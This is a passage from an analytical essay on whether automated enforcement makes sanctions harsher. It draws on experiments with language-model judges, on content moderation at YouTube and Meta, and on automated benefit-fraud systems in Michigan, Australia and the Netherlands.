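Formalism is only as harsh as the rule being applied. In the accident case, following the law cut the passenger's damages by two-thirds in half of the versions and did not reduce them in the others. In the benefits office, the outcome for the claimant with the emergency operation would depend on whether anyone had written an exception.

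Sticking to the rule can even make decisions milder. *Judge AI* cites research on bail in New York, where judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime. A statistical model that predicted flight risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9 percent without any increase in crime. The result shows that human discretion doesn't always favour the defendant, although the model predicted an outcome instead of interpreting a law and was not a language model.

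Model judges are less dependable when a case has no clear answer. *Silicon Formalism* cites tests in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 had to decide which side should win invented legal disputes. The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again, some on up to half of the questions. Those models are now old, but an enforcer's borderline cases will be more like these disputes than like the accident case.

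### The length of a sentence

*LLMs on Trial* (2025) studies punishment more directly than research on upholding convictions does, because it examines the sentences that models give under Chinese criminal law. To compare different kinds of punishment, it converts them all to months in prison, counting life imprisonment as 400 months and immediate execution as 600. It then tests whether labels attached to a case are associated with longer or shorter sentences.

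For GLM-4, a Chinese model, 9 of the 25 labels in one category had a statistically significant association, at a threshold where chance alone would produce two or three. This is evidence of inconsistency but not of severity, because a model could give one group of defendants longer sentences than another while being too lenient to both.

The obvious benchmark for a model's severity is how harshly human judges sentenced the same cases, but Ryberg's objection to sentencing algorithms applies here too. If human sentences are already longer than people deserve, a model that matches them is too harsh, and one that gives shorter sentences may be about right.

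### Separating disposition from objective

Researchers would test whether harshness comes from the model or from its instructions by giving the same model the same cases and varying only the instruction. Suppose the benefits office assembles 200 cases, from forgotten forms to forged payslips, and lets the model choose anything from no action to a 12-month ban. The table shows the average ban, in months, that two imaginary models might impose for a forgotten form.

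| Instruction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No stated aim | 0.5 | 4 |
| Be fair to the claimant | 0.5 | 4 |
| Deter future violations | 5 | 4.5 |
| Apply a regulation that prescribes a warning | 0 | 0 |

Model A is harsh because of its objective, so the office could fix it by changing the instruction. Model B is harsh whatever its objective, and asking it to be fair doesn't help. A written schedule does help, provided the model follows rules as closely as GPT-5 did in the accident case.

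The word "deter" might make a model sterner merely because people use it when discussing punishment. To check this, the researchers could tell the model in some runs that bans prevent more violations than warnings, and in others that bans lead to more violations. A model pursuing deterrence would switch to warnings in the second group, while a model with a harsh disposition, or one reacting to the word, would keep imposing bans.

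The test would also need to let the model choose among several sanctions, unlike the all-or-nothing penalty in *Outraged AI*, and have a group of people decide the same cases. Balagopalan and colleagues' labelling study showed that a model can also be harsh by finding too many violations, so the test should include cases in which the claimant did nothing wrong.

None of these experiments fully compares deterring, applying the rule and being fair, but *Judge AI* comes closest. Posner and Saran took the version of the appeal in which precedent was against a sympathetic defendant and told GPT-4o to apply one of five judicial philosophies, including formalism and its rival, legal realism, which allows judges to consider morality and policy. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time. When told to apply realism, it gave policy reasons for the same result it had reached under formalism. Yet when Posner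 and Saran asked it how five fictional judges with different philosophies would vote, it predicted that they would disagree.

If enforcement worked the same way, telling a model to be fair might change its explanation of a ban without changing the ban. But enforcement may work differently. The experiment tested one old model on one case with a clear precedent, and the model could only uphold or reverse. Asking the same model to act as a scholar did change its decisions. The warden's small fines also suggest that instructions can affect the size of a penalty, although nobody tested that warden without the request for restraint.

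The missing experiment would be small. Running 200 cases under four instructions, ten times each, takes 8,000 decisions per model, and adding the two kinds of evidence about bans to the deterrence runs takes another 4,000. Liu and colleagues collected 796,100 decisions for their study of unfair splits. An agency could run the test on its own cases before deploying a model and repeat it whenever the supplier released a new version.

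## The record of automated content moderation

Large platforms usually use software to find posts that may break the rules, then penalize the account according to a schedule written by people. Platforms seem to let a program choose the sanction less often, though Meta did so with suspected scrapers. Moderation records are therefore better evidence about detection and penalty schedules than about optimizers. A platform's objective still matters because it influences how much evidence the platform requires before it acts.

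### YouTube's decision to remove too much

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software flagged suspicious videos and people checked them, finding millions every quarter that broke no rules. When reviewers had to stay home in spring 2020, the company could either remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check or let the software remove videos by itself. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to rely on the software because, although it expected to take down innocent videos, it thought leaving harmful ones up would be worse.

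YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, roughly double the first-quarter total, and software was first to detect 95 percent of them, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The increase was steeper where YouTube had deliberately accepted lower accuracy. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. The counts in the table come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

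| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Channels removed | about 2 million | about 2 million |

Creators appealed fewer than 3 percent of removals and half of those appeals succeeded, so successful appeals amounted to 1.4 percent of all removals. The true share of mistakes was probably higher, because many people who lose an innocent video never appeal. It was not necessarily as high as half, because creators presumably appealed the removals where they had a good case.

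Automation made YouTube's removals more numerous and less accurate, but apparently didn't make the penalties on channels heavier. YouTube stopped giving strikes for videos that software had removed without human review, unless the company was very confident that they broke the rules, and the number of channels it removed stayed flat.

The extra mistakes occurred because people had knowingly changed the objective. By the threshold formula given earlier, a platform that considers a missed violation three times as bad as a wrongful removal should remove any video with more than a 25 percent chance of breaking the rules. Its software will then make many classification errors, many of which people could prevent by choosing a higher threshold.

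### How strikes add up

On YouTube, a first strike stops a channel from posting for a week and a second stops it for two weeks. YouTube removes the channel after a third strike within 90 days, according to its help pages.

A strike system can magnify detection errors. Suppose a channel posts 60 innocent videos in 90 days and the software wrongly removes 1 percent of such videos at random. Ignoring appeals and the weeks when the channel can't post, it has about a 2 percent chance of getting three strikes and being terminated. If the error rate doubles to 2 percent, the chance rises to about 12 percent, roughly five times as high. YouTube kept its extra mistakes from having this effect in 2020 by withholding most strikes.

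Facebook has a longer ladder, which Meta's *Restricting accounts* sets out for most violations.

| Strikes | Usual consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2–6 | Temporary loss of particular features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | No posting or commenting for 3 days |
| 9 | No posting or commenting for 7 days |
| 10 or more | No posting or commenting for 30 days |

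Meta removes the accounts of people who keep breaking its rules. It can remove an account at once for the most serious violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation content, and other serious violations bring extra restrictions from the first strike. But strikes expire after a year, and Meta may count several posts removed together as one strike, according to its *Counting strikes*. PhoneArena reports that users can also clear a first strike by taking a short course on the rule they broke, though only once in 12 months.

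For ordinary violations, Facebook's penalties depend more on how often someone breaks the rules than on how serious each violation is. They also depend on how much someone posts. Suppose one post in 1,000 breaks a rule by accident and Facebook catches every violation. Someone who posts 20 times a day would collect about seven strikes in a year, enough for a one-day posting ban. Someone who posts once a week would probably get none in ten years, despite being no more careful.

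If Facebook caught only one violation in ten, the heavy poster would get a strike about every 16 months. Strikes would usually expire before they added up, and the person might never get beyond warnings. Better detection can therefore make sanctions harsher even if the penalty schedule stays the same, as it did with the fines that were set for a time when few violations were caught.

### Facebook's turn to warnings

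Before 2023, Facebook was quick to impose long penalties, such as a 30-day block on posting. *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (Bickert, 2023) gives the example of someone who writes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" to a friend they are taking out to dinner. The post could count as a threat of violence, and a few such mistakes could put the user in what people called "Facebook jail". Meta now typically waits until the seventh violation before it stops someone from posting. The Oversight Board (2023), which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, welcomed the change and noted that it had long objected that the penalties could be disproportionate and opaque.

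Meta's analysis found that nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. Bickert infers that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. The figure is limited evidence for this because it has no comparison group. Someone who breaks a rule by accident once a year on average has about an 85 percent chance of going 60 days without doing it again, whatever Meta does. The figure also excludes violations that Meta failed to detect.

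Bickert also said that Meta did not expect the milder penalties to have a material effect on how much violating content people saw, since it would keep removing the same posts. According to Bickert, Meta had also found that long blocks made violation trends harder to spot and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. A blocked user cannot post, so the platform gets no new evidence of whether that user is a persistent offender. If long blocks have this effect, a heavy penalty can lower compliance by making detection worse, which would count against premise 2 of the argument for a harsh optimum.

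The old system was harsh because of its penalty schedule, though it penalized some people because of classification errors. A schedule that starts with warnings also suits users who don't know the rules. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) cites studies finding that people often first learn of a platform's rule when they break it, frequently by accident.

### Fewer mistakes and some more violations

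In January 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company had been enforcing its rules too aggressively. He estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a shift toward focusing the company's software on illegal content and severe violations and relying more on user reports for the rest.

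Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the time of its first-quarter report. By the second-quarter report, it had cut them by more than 75 percent on a weekly basis, according to a passage quoted by The Post Millennial. But a platform can reduce its mistakes simply by removing fewer posts. If 15 percent of the posts it removes are innocent, cutting removals from 1,000 to 250 reduces mistakes from 150 to about 38, a fall of 75 percent with no gain in accuracy. Social Media Today similarly criticized Meta for letting through harmful content its systems could detect and presenting this as a success.

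Precision, Meta's term for the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) first reported it, at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. By the end of June 2026 it averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Kaplan's estimate implies a precision of 80 to 90 percent in December 2024, so precision may have improved a lot or hardly at all.

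Meta estimates precision by having people check samples of the content it has acted on. Meta's *Precision* says the measure covers most but not all enforcement actions. It also counts pieces of content, so it doesn't measure how many accounts were wrongly banned. An average can also hide a sudden failure. Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful actions for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period.

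Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook that quarter to the gentler approach, which was meant to reduce mistakes. Later figures are harder to interpret because Meta retrained its reviewers in the third quarter, which changed how they labelled the samples behind its estimates. Violent content rose again on Facebook in the first half of 2026, from about 0.15 to 0.20 percent, but Meta attributes that rise to world events.

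Better detection can ease the trade-off. In the same half-year, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent after Meta used language models to find what its older systems had missed, while overall precision stayed about the same. Where detection doesn't improve, the platform has to choose between more mistakes and more violations. Meta's earlier over-enforcement came from classification error, but how much error to accept was a choice about the objective, as it had been at YouTube.

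### Disputed bans

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook, often for supposedly breaking its rule against child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted reporters, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. One, a 21-year-old woman in Texas, wondered whether the software had reacted to a photo of her and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Meta never told her which post was at fault. It restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised the case.

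Human review did not always help. Instagram banned a former teacher from London under the same rule in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the violation. Instagram apologized and restored his account in July, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him. Meta admitted wrongly banning some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

The complaints continued in 2026. Camille Hanson ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers when Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said no further review was possible (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and for human review of appeals.

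Meta said that its new AI tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. It also said that its older tools had banned the five accounts reporters asked about. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that language models had taken over about half of review requests by June 2026. The company aims to automate at least 90 percent of the work for some types of violation by the end of the year.

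A reviewer is useful only if it catches the first decision-maker's mistakes, and one that is more accurate on average may not catch more of them. Suppose software wrongly bans 100 people and all of them appeal. A reviewer that makes unrelated mistakes in 10 percent of cases would leave ten of the bans in place. A reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as the software might uphold 80, even if it were more accurate across all cases. Meta's figures therefore don't show whether its models are a good check on other models.

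Classification errors caused many of these bans, but the penalty schedule made the errors so harmful. A single finding of child sexual exploitation can lead straight to a ban, so misclassifying a swimsuit photo can bring the heaviest sanction and a terrible accusation. Meta's *Disabling accounts* says the company may also ban people for liking or saving violating content, or for belonging to a group it removed under its more severe rules, so someone could lose an account without having posted anything.

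Banning people who really share such material is easy to defend. But removing a post and banning its author are separate decisions that need not require the same evidence. A platform could hide a suspicious image immediately and wait for stronger evidence before banning the account. YouTube did something similar in 2020.

Some disputed sanctions have involved political accounts. In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually heavy posting, then said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles in rapid bursts and had wrongly taken the account down. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts during the election. Meta blamed technical errors, but prosecutors argued that the errors differed by candidate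 and that this undermined Meta's explanation. His opponent's campaign also complained of unfair treatment.

*Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) cites critics who call the bans censorship because they often hit queer and progressive accounts. Individual cases can't settle whether the critics are right, because they don't show how often Meta wrongly bans other users. Outsiders would need error rates for each group of users, which Meta's global precision figures don't provide.

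### The missing middle on Instagram

The Oversight Board's first decision on an account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The board upheld the permanent ban because it found the threats credible and severe, and noted that many earlier sanctions had not changed the user's behaviour.

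Meta had previously restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but only by stopping it from broadcasting live. Unlike Facebook, Instagram does not temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so the restriction has no effect on anyone else. The board doubted that it worked even on users who could broadcast, especially when the violation was an ordinary post. It suggested instead a period in which the user could view content but not post.

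The board also criticized Meta's rules on the most serious violations. Meta could either ban the account permanently or apply its usual strike system, with no intermediate penalty for cases with mitigating circumstances. The published rules were also inconsistent, with one page listing 30-day restrictions after five strikes and another after ten.

A schedule with no intermediate penalties produces sanctions that are either too light or too heavy. In this case, the user repeatedly faced a nearly meaningless restriction, then the maximum penalty. Meta's staff reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, so automation did not cause the severity. People created the gap in the schedule, and an automated enforcer limited to the same options would have the same problem.

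The board's decision to uphold this ban is weak evidence of whether the disputed bans were justified, because Meta chose the case and the threats in it were unusually clear. The board received more than 750 eligible public comments, many from users who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted. The board has no authority to hear their appeals. Because the case was a pilot, it offered Meta principles instead of formal recommendations.

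More detailed rules would make decisions more consistent, but the board warns that too much detail leads to "robotic analysis" that misses signs of harm. Blackwell ran design workshops with 33 practitioners from technology companies and civil society, who agreed that good moderation is both consistent and sensitive to context. Blackwell concludes that companies fail at this partly because they look for universal solutions, which produce vague, Western-centric policies, and that the technical limits of automated enforcement make the problem worse. The workshops gathered practitioners' views of what goes wrong and can't show how often it does. But the findings explain how a platform could punish the same words identically in two countries when they are a joke in one and a threat in the other.

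### Violations that nobody sanctions

Evidence from Twitter in 2022 suggests that automation does not reliably make enforcement stricter. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected every public tweet from one day that September, before Elon Musk bought the company. Trained native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000 tweets in eight languages. Five months later, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had suspended 8.4 percent of the users who posted them.

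Twitter also failed to treat worse posts more severely. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, although they were so rare that the study could have missed a modest difference. With other characteristics held constant, hateful tweets were not detectably more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content was 17 points more likely. People can experience moderation as harsh even when a platform moderates very little. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) recounts how, in 2021, Twitter removed one of Grimm's tweets within seconds and locked Grimm's account for expressing the hope that oil executives would face capital punishment.

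The study also tested whether software could have done the job alone. No classifier, at any threshold, caught most of the hate without also flagging many innocent tweets. GPT-5.1, a much newer language model, caught a lot of hate but with very low precision.

Much of the difficulty comes from the rarity of hate speech. About 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful, and half of those fell within the 3.2 percent that the best classifiers rated most suspicious. In a million tweets, that 3.2 percent would be 32,000, of which only about 1,450 would be hateful. Removing all 32,000 would delete more than 30,000 non-hateful tweets and still miss half the hateful ones. If each removal brought a strike, undeserved strikes would outnumber deserved ones by about 20 to 1.

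Ranking tweets this way is still useful if people make the final decision. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who reviewed the tweets that seemed most hateful and had attracted the most attention. A staff of the size Twitter reported would have prevented about a quarter of the exposure to hate. Preventing 80 percent in English would have cost about 1.3 percent of the company's annual revenue. Tonneau and colleagues therefore blame how companies allocate resources more than the technology. Twitter's record shows no sign of the heavier penalties that Becker's model would suggest to make up for weak detection, perhaps because removing hate was never the company's only goal.

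Platforms also have sanctions milder than removal. Meta describes its approach as "remove, reduce and inform", where reducing, or demotion, means showing a post to fewer people. Twitter's policy also allowed demotion, but Tonneau and colleagues found no sign that it limited the reach of violent hate, although they could measure only engagement, not views. A mild option makes enforcement more proportionate only if the platform uses it. According to Blackwell, Meta significantly reduced both automated demotion and automated detection in January 2025.

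### Sanctions under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database. Grimm calculates that they reported about 500 million decisions a month in the second half of 2025, including more than 20 million account suspensions and 10 million terminations. Meta issued the vast majority of both. Suspensions and terminations, the most severe sanctions, together made up roughly 6 percent of decisions.

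Platforms have little reason to suspend a fake account before closing it, so a ratio of 10 million terminations to 20 million suspensions may not mean that they move too quickly to the maximum sanction. The totals don't separate fake accounts from those of real people. They also don't show how many decisions were wrong or whether the mix of sanctions became harsher as automation increased.

The Act also regulates sanctions. Article 14 requires platforms to be diligent, objective and proportionate when they enforce their own rules, and to consider users' fundamental rights. Article 17 requires them to give reasons for a restriction, including a demotion, and to disclose whether they used automated means. Article 23 requires them to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. Before suspending someone, they must consider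 how many illegal items the person posted, what share of the person's posts was illegal, how serious the violations were and, where possible, what the person intended.

Article 23 requires platforms to consider more than the number of strikes. In the earlier example, the person who posted 20 times a day reached seven strikes even though only one post in 1,000 was bad, and the platform would have to take that proportion into account. But Article 23 covers only illegal content, so a ban for breaking a platform's own rules falls under the vaguer duty in Article 14.

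Articles 20 and 21 cover appeals. Platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, and platforms may not rely on automation alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision does not bind the platform. Hanson ran her business from Portugal, where the Act applies. If software alone rejected her appeal, Meta broke the rule on automated answers. Meta also told her that she could not request another review, without mentioning her right to go to an outside body.

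## The record of automated fraud enforcement

Public agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands used automated systems to catch benefit fraud, and sent ruinous demands to people who had often done nothing worse than fill in a form badly. Courts, auditors and parliaments have examined these systems far more closely than outsiders have been able to examine a platform's bans, so these cases are the obvious place to look for an enforcer that drifted toward harsh sanctions.

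### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it worked. MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages employers reported for each quarter. If an employer didn't say which weeks the wages belonged to, the system spread them evenly over all 13 weeks of the quarter.

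Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and drew $300 a week in benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would attribute $500 of wages to each of those eight weeks, so she would seem to have claimed benefits while working.

The system then sent her a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and listing reasons she might have thought she was entitled to benefits. If she chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or certified her claim, MiDAS found intentional fraud, even if she denied giving false information.

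MiDAS also found fraud if a claimant didn't answer its questionnaire within 10 days online or 14 days by post. The questionnaire was easy to miss. MiDAS looked back over six years of claims, so it wrote to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. Its emails didn't mention fraud, and it kept posting letters to addresses that had returned earlier ones.

If people are silent because a message never reached them, their silence is no evidence of guilt. Suppose the system flags 100 people, of whom 20 lied and 80 didn't, and half of each group never see the questionnaire. The system then finds those 50 people guilty by default. Forty of them are innocent, the same 80 percent as among everyone flagged.

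A finding of fraud made the bill much larger. State law required the claimant to repay the benefits and added a penalty of twice that amount if the overpayment was below $500, or four times if it was larger or the claimant had committed fraud before. The woman in the example would owe $2,400 in benefits and $9,600 in penalties, plus interest of 1 percent a month, although she was entitled to everything she had received. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages. One plaintiff, whose former employer said she had quit voluntarily, didn't answer the questionnaire and got a bill for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

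The law reserved this penalty for people who had misled the agency on purpose. MiDAS determined intent using a set of if-then rules that could not distinguish deliberate deception from a mistake, so people who had made mistakes were also penalized.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a first state review of some of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a fuller review, which covered cases that claimants had not appealed.

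| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

In most of the reversals, the claimant had received too much money but had not intended fraud, so the demand for repayment was often right even though the penalty was wrong. The 70 percent is therefore not the share of claimants who had received the right amount. According to the court, reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, whether or not the person had lied, so the 85 percent is closer to the share of computer findings that lacked adequate evidence than to the share of people who were innocent.

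It is also unclear how automatic the process was. The agency estimated that only about 15 percent of its fraud findings came from what the plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit called auto-adjudication, but in its own review it classed 64 percent of the cases as resolved by computer. Staff could also make findings using the same if-then rules, which may help explain the high reversal rate in investigators' cases. Many of the errors came from averaging wages over a whole quarter. The agency had done this in 72 percent of one batch of 6,872 reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

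The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later began refunding more than $20.8 million. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency made another payment in fall 2022 and hired the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million.

### Australia's averaged debts

Robodebt, which the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019, relied on the same shortcut. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and spent the other 13 on benefits, and the tax office's record showed only his total for the year, A$26,000. Robodebt would treat him as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which he had truthfully reported earning nothing.

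The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes what happened next. The system notified the recipient that his figures differed from the tax office's and that he had to confirm or update them. If he didn't send enough evidence to explain the difference, the system treated the average as correct, calculated how much benefit he should have received and demanded the rest back. Someone who had left a job years earlier might struggle to find the payslips. A government claiming a debt normally has to show why it is owed, but Robodebt required the recipient to show that the government was wrong.

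The government could collect the debt from tax refunds, bank accounts or future benefits, and could add a penalty set by statute. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme described the penalty as an automatic 10 percent, in passages collected in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. This was much lower than Michigan's 400 percent, and most of the harm came from the debts themselves.

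Under Robodebt, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The scheme's error rate depends on what counts as an error. Legally, every debt that rested only on averaged income was invalid, but some of these people had been overpaid. When the government recalculated their debts from other information, some turned out to owe at least as much as it had already taken from them. Others sent in payslips or bank statements as soon as they got the first letter, and the government used these to establish a valid debt. The tax match could therefore be a reasonable way to choose whose records to check, despite being a terrible way to calculate debts.

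By May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The government did not appeal and ran the scheme for another two and a half years. In 2021 it settled a class action for A$112 million, in addition to withdrawing the debts and promising refunds.

The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Claimants used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. That claim never went to trial. In June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia approved a second settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), with A$475 million in compensation plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement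 approved* (2026). Those who qualify can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The money can't undo all the harm. The court accepted that there were many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt.

### Full repayment in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance. In the early years, it checked whether they were entitled to it only after paying, sometimes up to five years later. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes two ways parents came under suspicion.

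One Dutch risk model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. Staff manually checked the applications it selected and could ask for more documents. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the country's data protection agency later found the process discriminatory.

The other way was to act against parents as a group, without scoring each one. When officials suspected a childcare organization of fraud, they stopped the allowances of the parents who used it, sometimes without warning, and investigated individuals later. They called this the 80/20 approach and accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents.

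Once officials found a fault, parents could have to repay their entire allowance. Suppose childcare cost €11,000 a year and the allowance covered €10,000, but the parents paid only €700 of the remaining €1,000. If the allowance covered the same share of the €10,700 actually paid, the parents would repay about €270. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the tax office set the allowance at zero and demanded the full €10,000.

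Parents could normally ask for a repayment plan that suited their income. But if the tax office suspected malice or gross negligence, which it did readily, they had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, or about €417 a month in this example. Those who couldn't pay risked losing their car or home. In one real case, a mother claimed 30 extra minutes of childcare to make up for claiming too little in an earlier week. The tax office called it fraud and stopped all her benefits, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

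Responsibility for this penalty is harder to assign than in Michigan, because legislators left too little room for mercy and officials and judges used even less than the law allowed. In 2004, the advisory department of the Council of State recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused because it thought the tax office had to work like a machine to handle so many payments. The inquiry also found that the courts had applied the law more ruthlessly than its text required. The council's judicial division, the country's highest administrative court, upheld full repayment until October 2019. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), it did so even after the disastrous consequences had become known, and apologized in 2021.

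The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By then, according to DutchNews.nl (2021), at least 10,000 people had been labelled fraudsters, and the government had promised them at least €30,000 each. That implies a total of at least €300 million. The inquiry concluded that most of the accusations were wrong, but this is a judgment about the whole affair, not a measured error rate. Three years after the resignation, families were still waiting for redress.

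### Who decided how much people owed

None of the three systems searched for the penalty that would produce the most compliance.

| | What the software did | Who set the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Flagged claims, inferred intent and started collection | Legislators, who fixed the multiple |
| Australia | Estimated income and calculated the debt | Officials, who chose averaging, and legislators, who set the added penalty |
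| Netherlands | Selected applications for checks | Officials and judges, who read the law as requiring full repayment |

In both Michigan and the Netherlands, harsh rules existed before the computer systems that applied them to more people. Michigan's agency used the same penalty multiples before it had MiDAS, so automation did not raise them. In December 2010 the agency told one claimant to repay $4,794 and pay a further $18,276 in penalties, according to a court opinion published by FindLaw. Dutch officials were also demanding full repayment before they had the computer system that made large-scale risk checks possible.

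Better detection can make an old penalty excessive, as happened with fines written when detection was rare. If Michigan's legislators had been following the standard formula, a total bill of five times the overpayment would have fit a detection rate of 20 percent. But MiDAS's more basic fault was that it greatly increased the number of fraud findings without evidence that it had found more fraud, so even a penalty suited to its detection rate would have punished the wrong people.

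The software did influence severity indirectly. In Michigan, a finding that someone had lied rather than made a mistake multiplied a debt of $500 or more by five, so the program that made this finding in effect determined the sanction. It selected the heavier one because people had written rules that treated silence and certain answers as proof of intent. An optimizer given control of those rules could make enforcement much harsher without changing the penalty schedule. A cap on penalties wouldn't prevent this, because each penalty would still be lawful.

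The Dutch affair comes closest to drift, meaning harshness that nobody chose as a policy. Two successive state secretaries testified that they hadn't known how the tax office treated parents. In late 2013, a committee of ministers wrote to parliament that unintentional errors were different from fraud and that action should be proportionate, while the tax office was doing the opposite. But calling this drift can be too generous to the people involved. The severity grew out of many human decisions, and several of the people who made them knew what they were doing. The tax office had asked the courts to confirm its approach, and some officials had warned in 2013 that full repayment was a very severe penalty for uninformed parents.

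### Savings targets as objectives

A savings target can affect an agency much as a compliance objective affects an AI. Suppose a data match suggests that 100 people each owe $1,000, but only 40 of them do. If the agency investigates each case for $200, it spends $20,000 and recovers $40,000, a net gain of $20,000. If it instead skips the investigations and demands payment from everyone who can't prove that they owe nothing, and half of the 60 innocent people can't find their payslips, it collects $70,000. The agency gains three and a half times as much without increasing any penalty.

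In this example the agency gains by lowering the standard of proof. That fits Robodebt better than the argument for a harsh optimum, which is about the size of sanctions. In the 2015 budget, the Australian government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The Royal Commission found that the minister's drive for savings led to "a pervasive sense of pressure" among officials. Government lawyers had already advised that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal to cabinet dealt with this problem by not mentioning averaging and falsely stating that the way of assessing income would not change.

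The officials who wanted the savings also described the legal constraint to cabinet, which is one way an institution differs from a program with hard constraints. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, an anti-corruption watchdog later found that one senior official had misled the ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme.

Robodebt's savings goal eventually reached A$4.7 billion, but the scheme saved only A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. That is a net loss of A$565 million, before the second settlement. While the scheme was running, every wrongful payment looked like a success, and the refunds and legal bills came years later. An agency judged on its net result over a decade would have had good reason to drop the scheme, even if it didn't care about the people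 who received the letters. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such forecasts, which would at least let the finance department challenge them.

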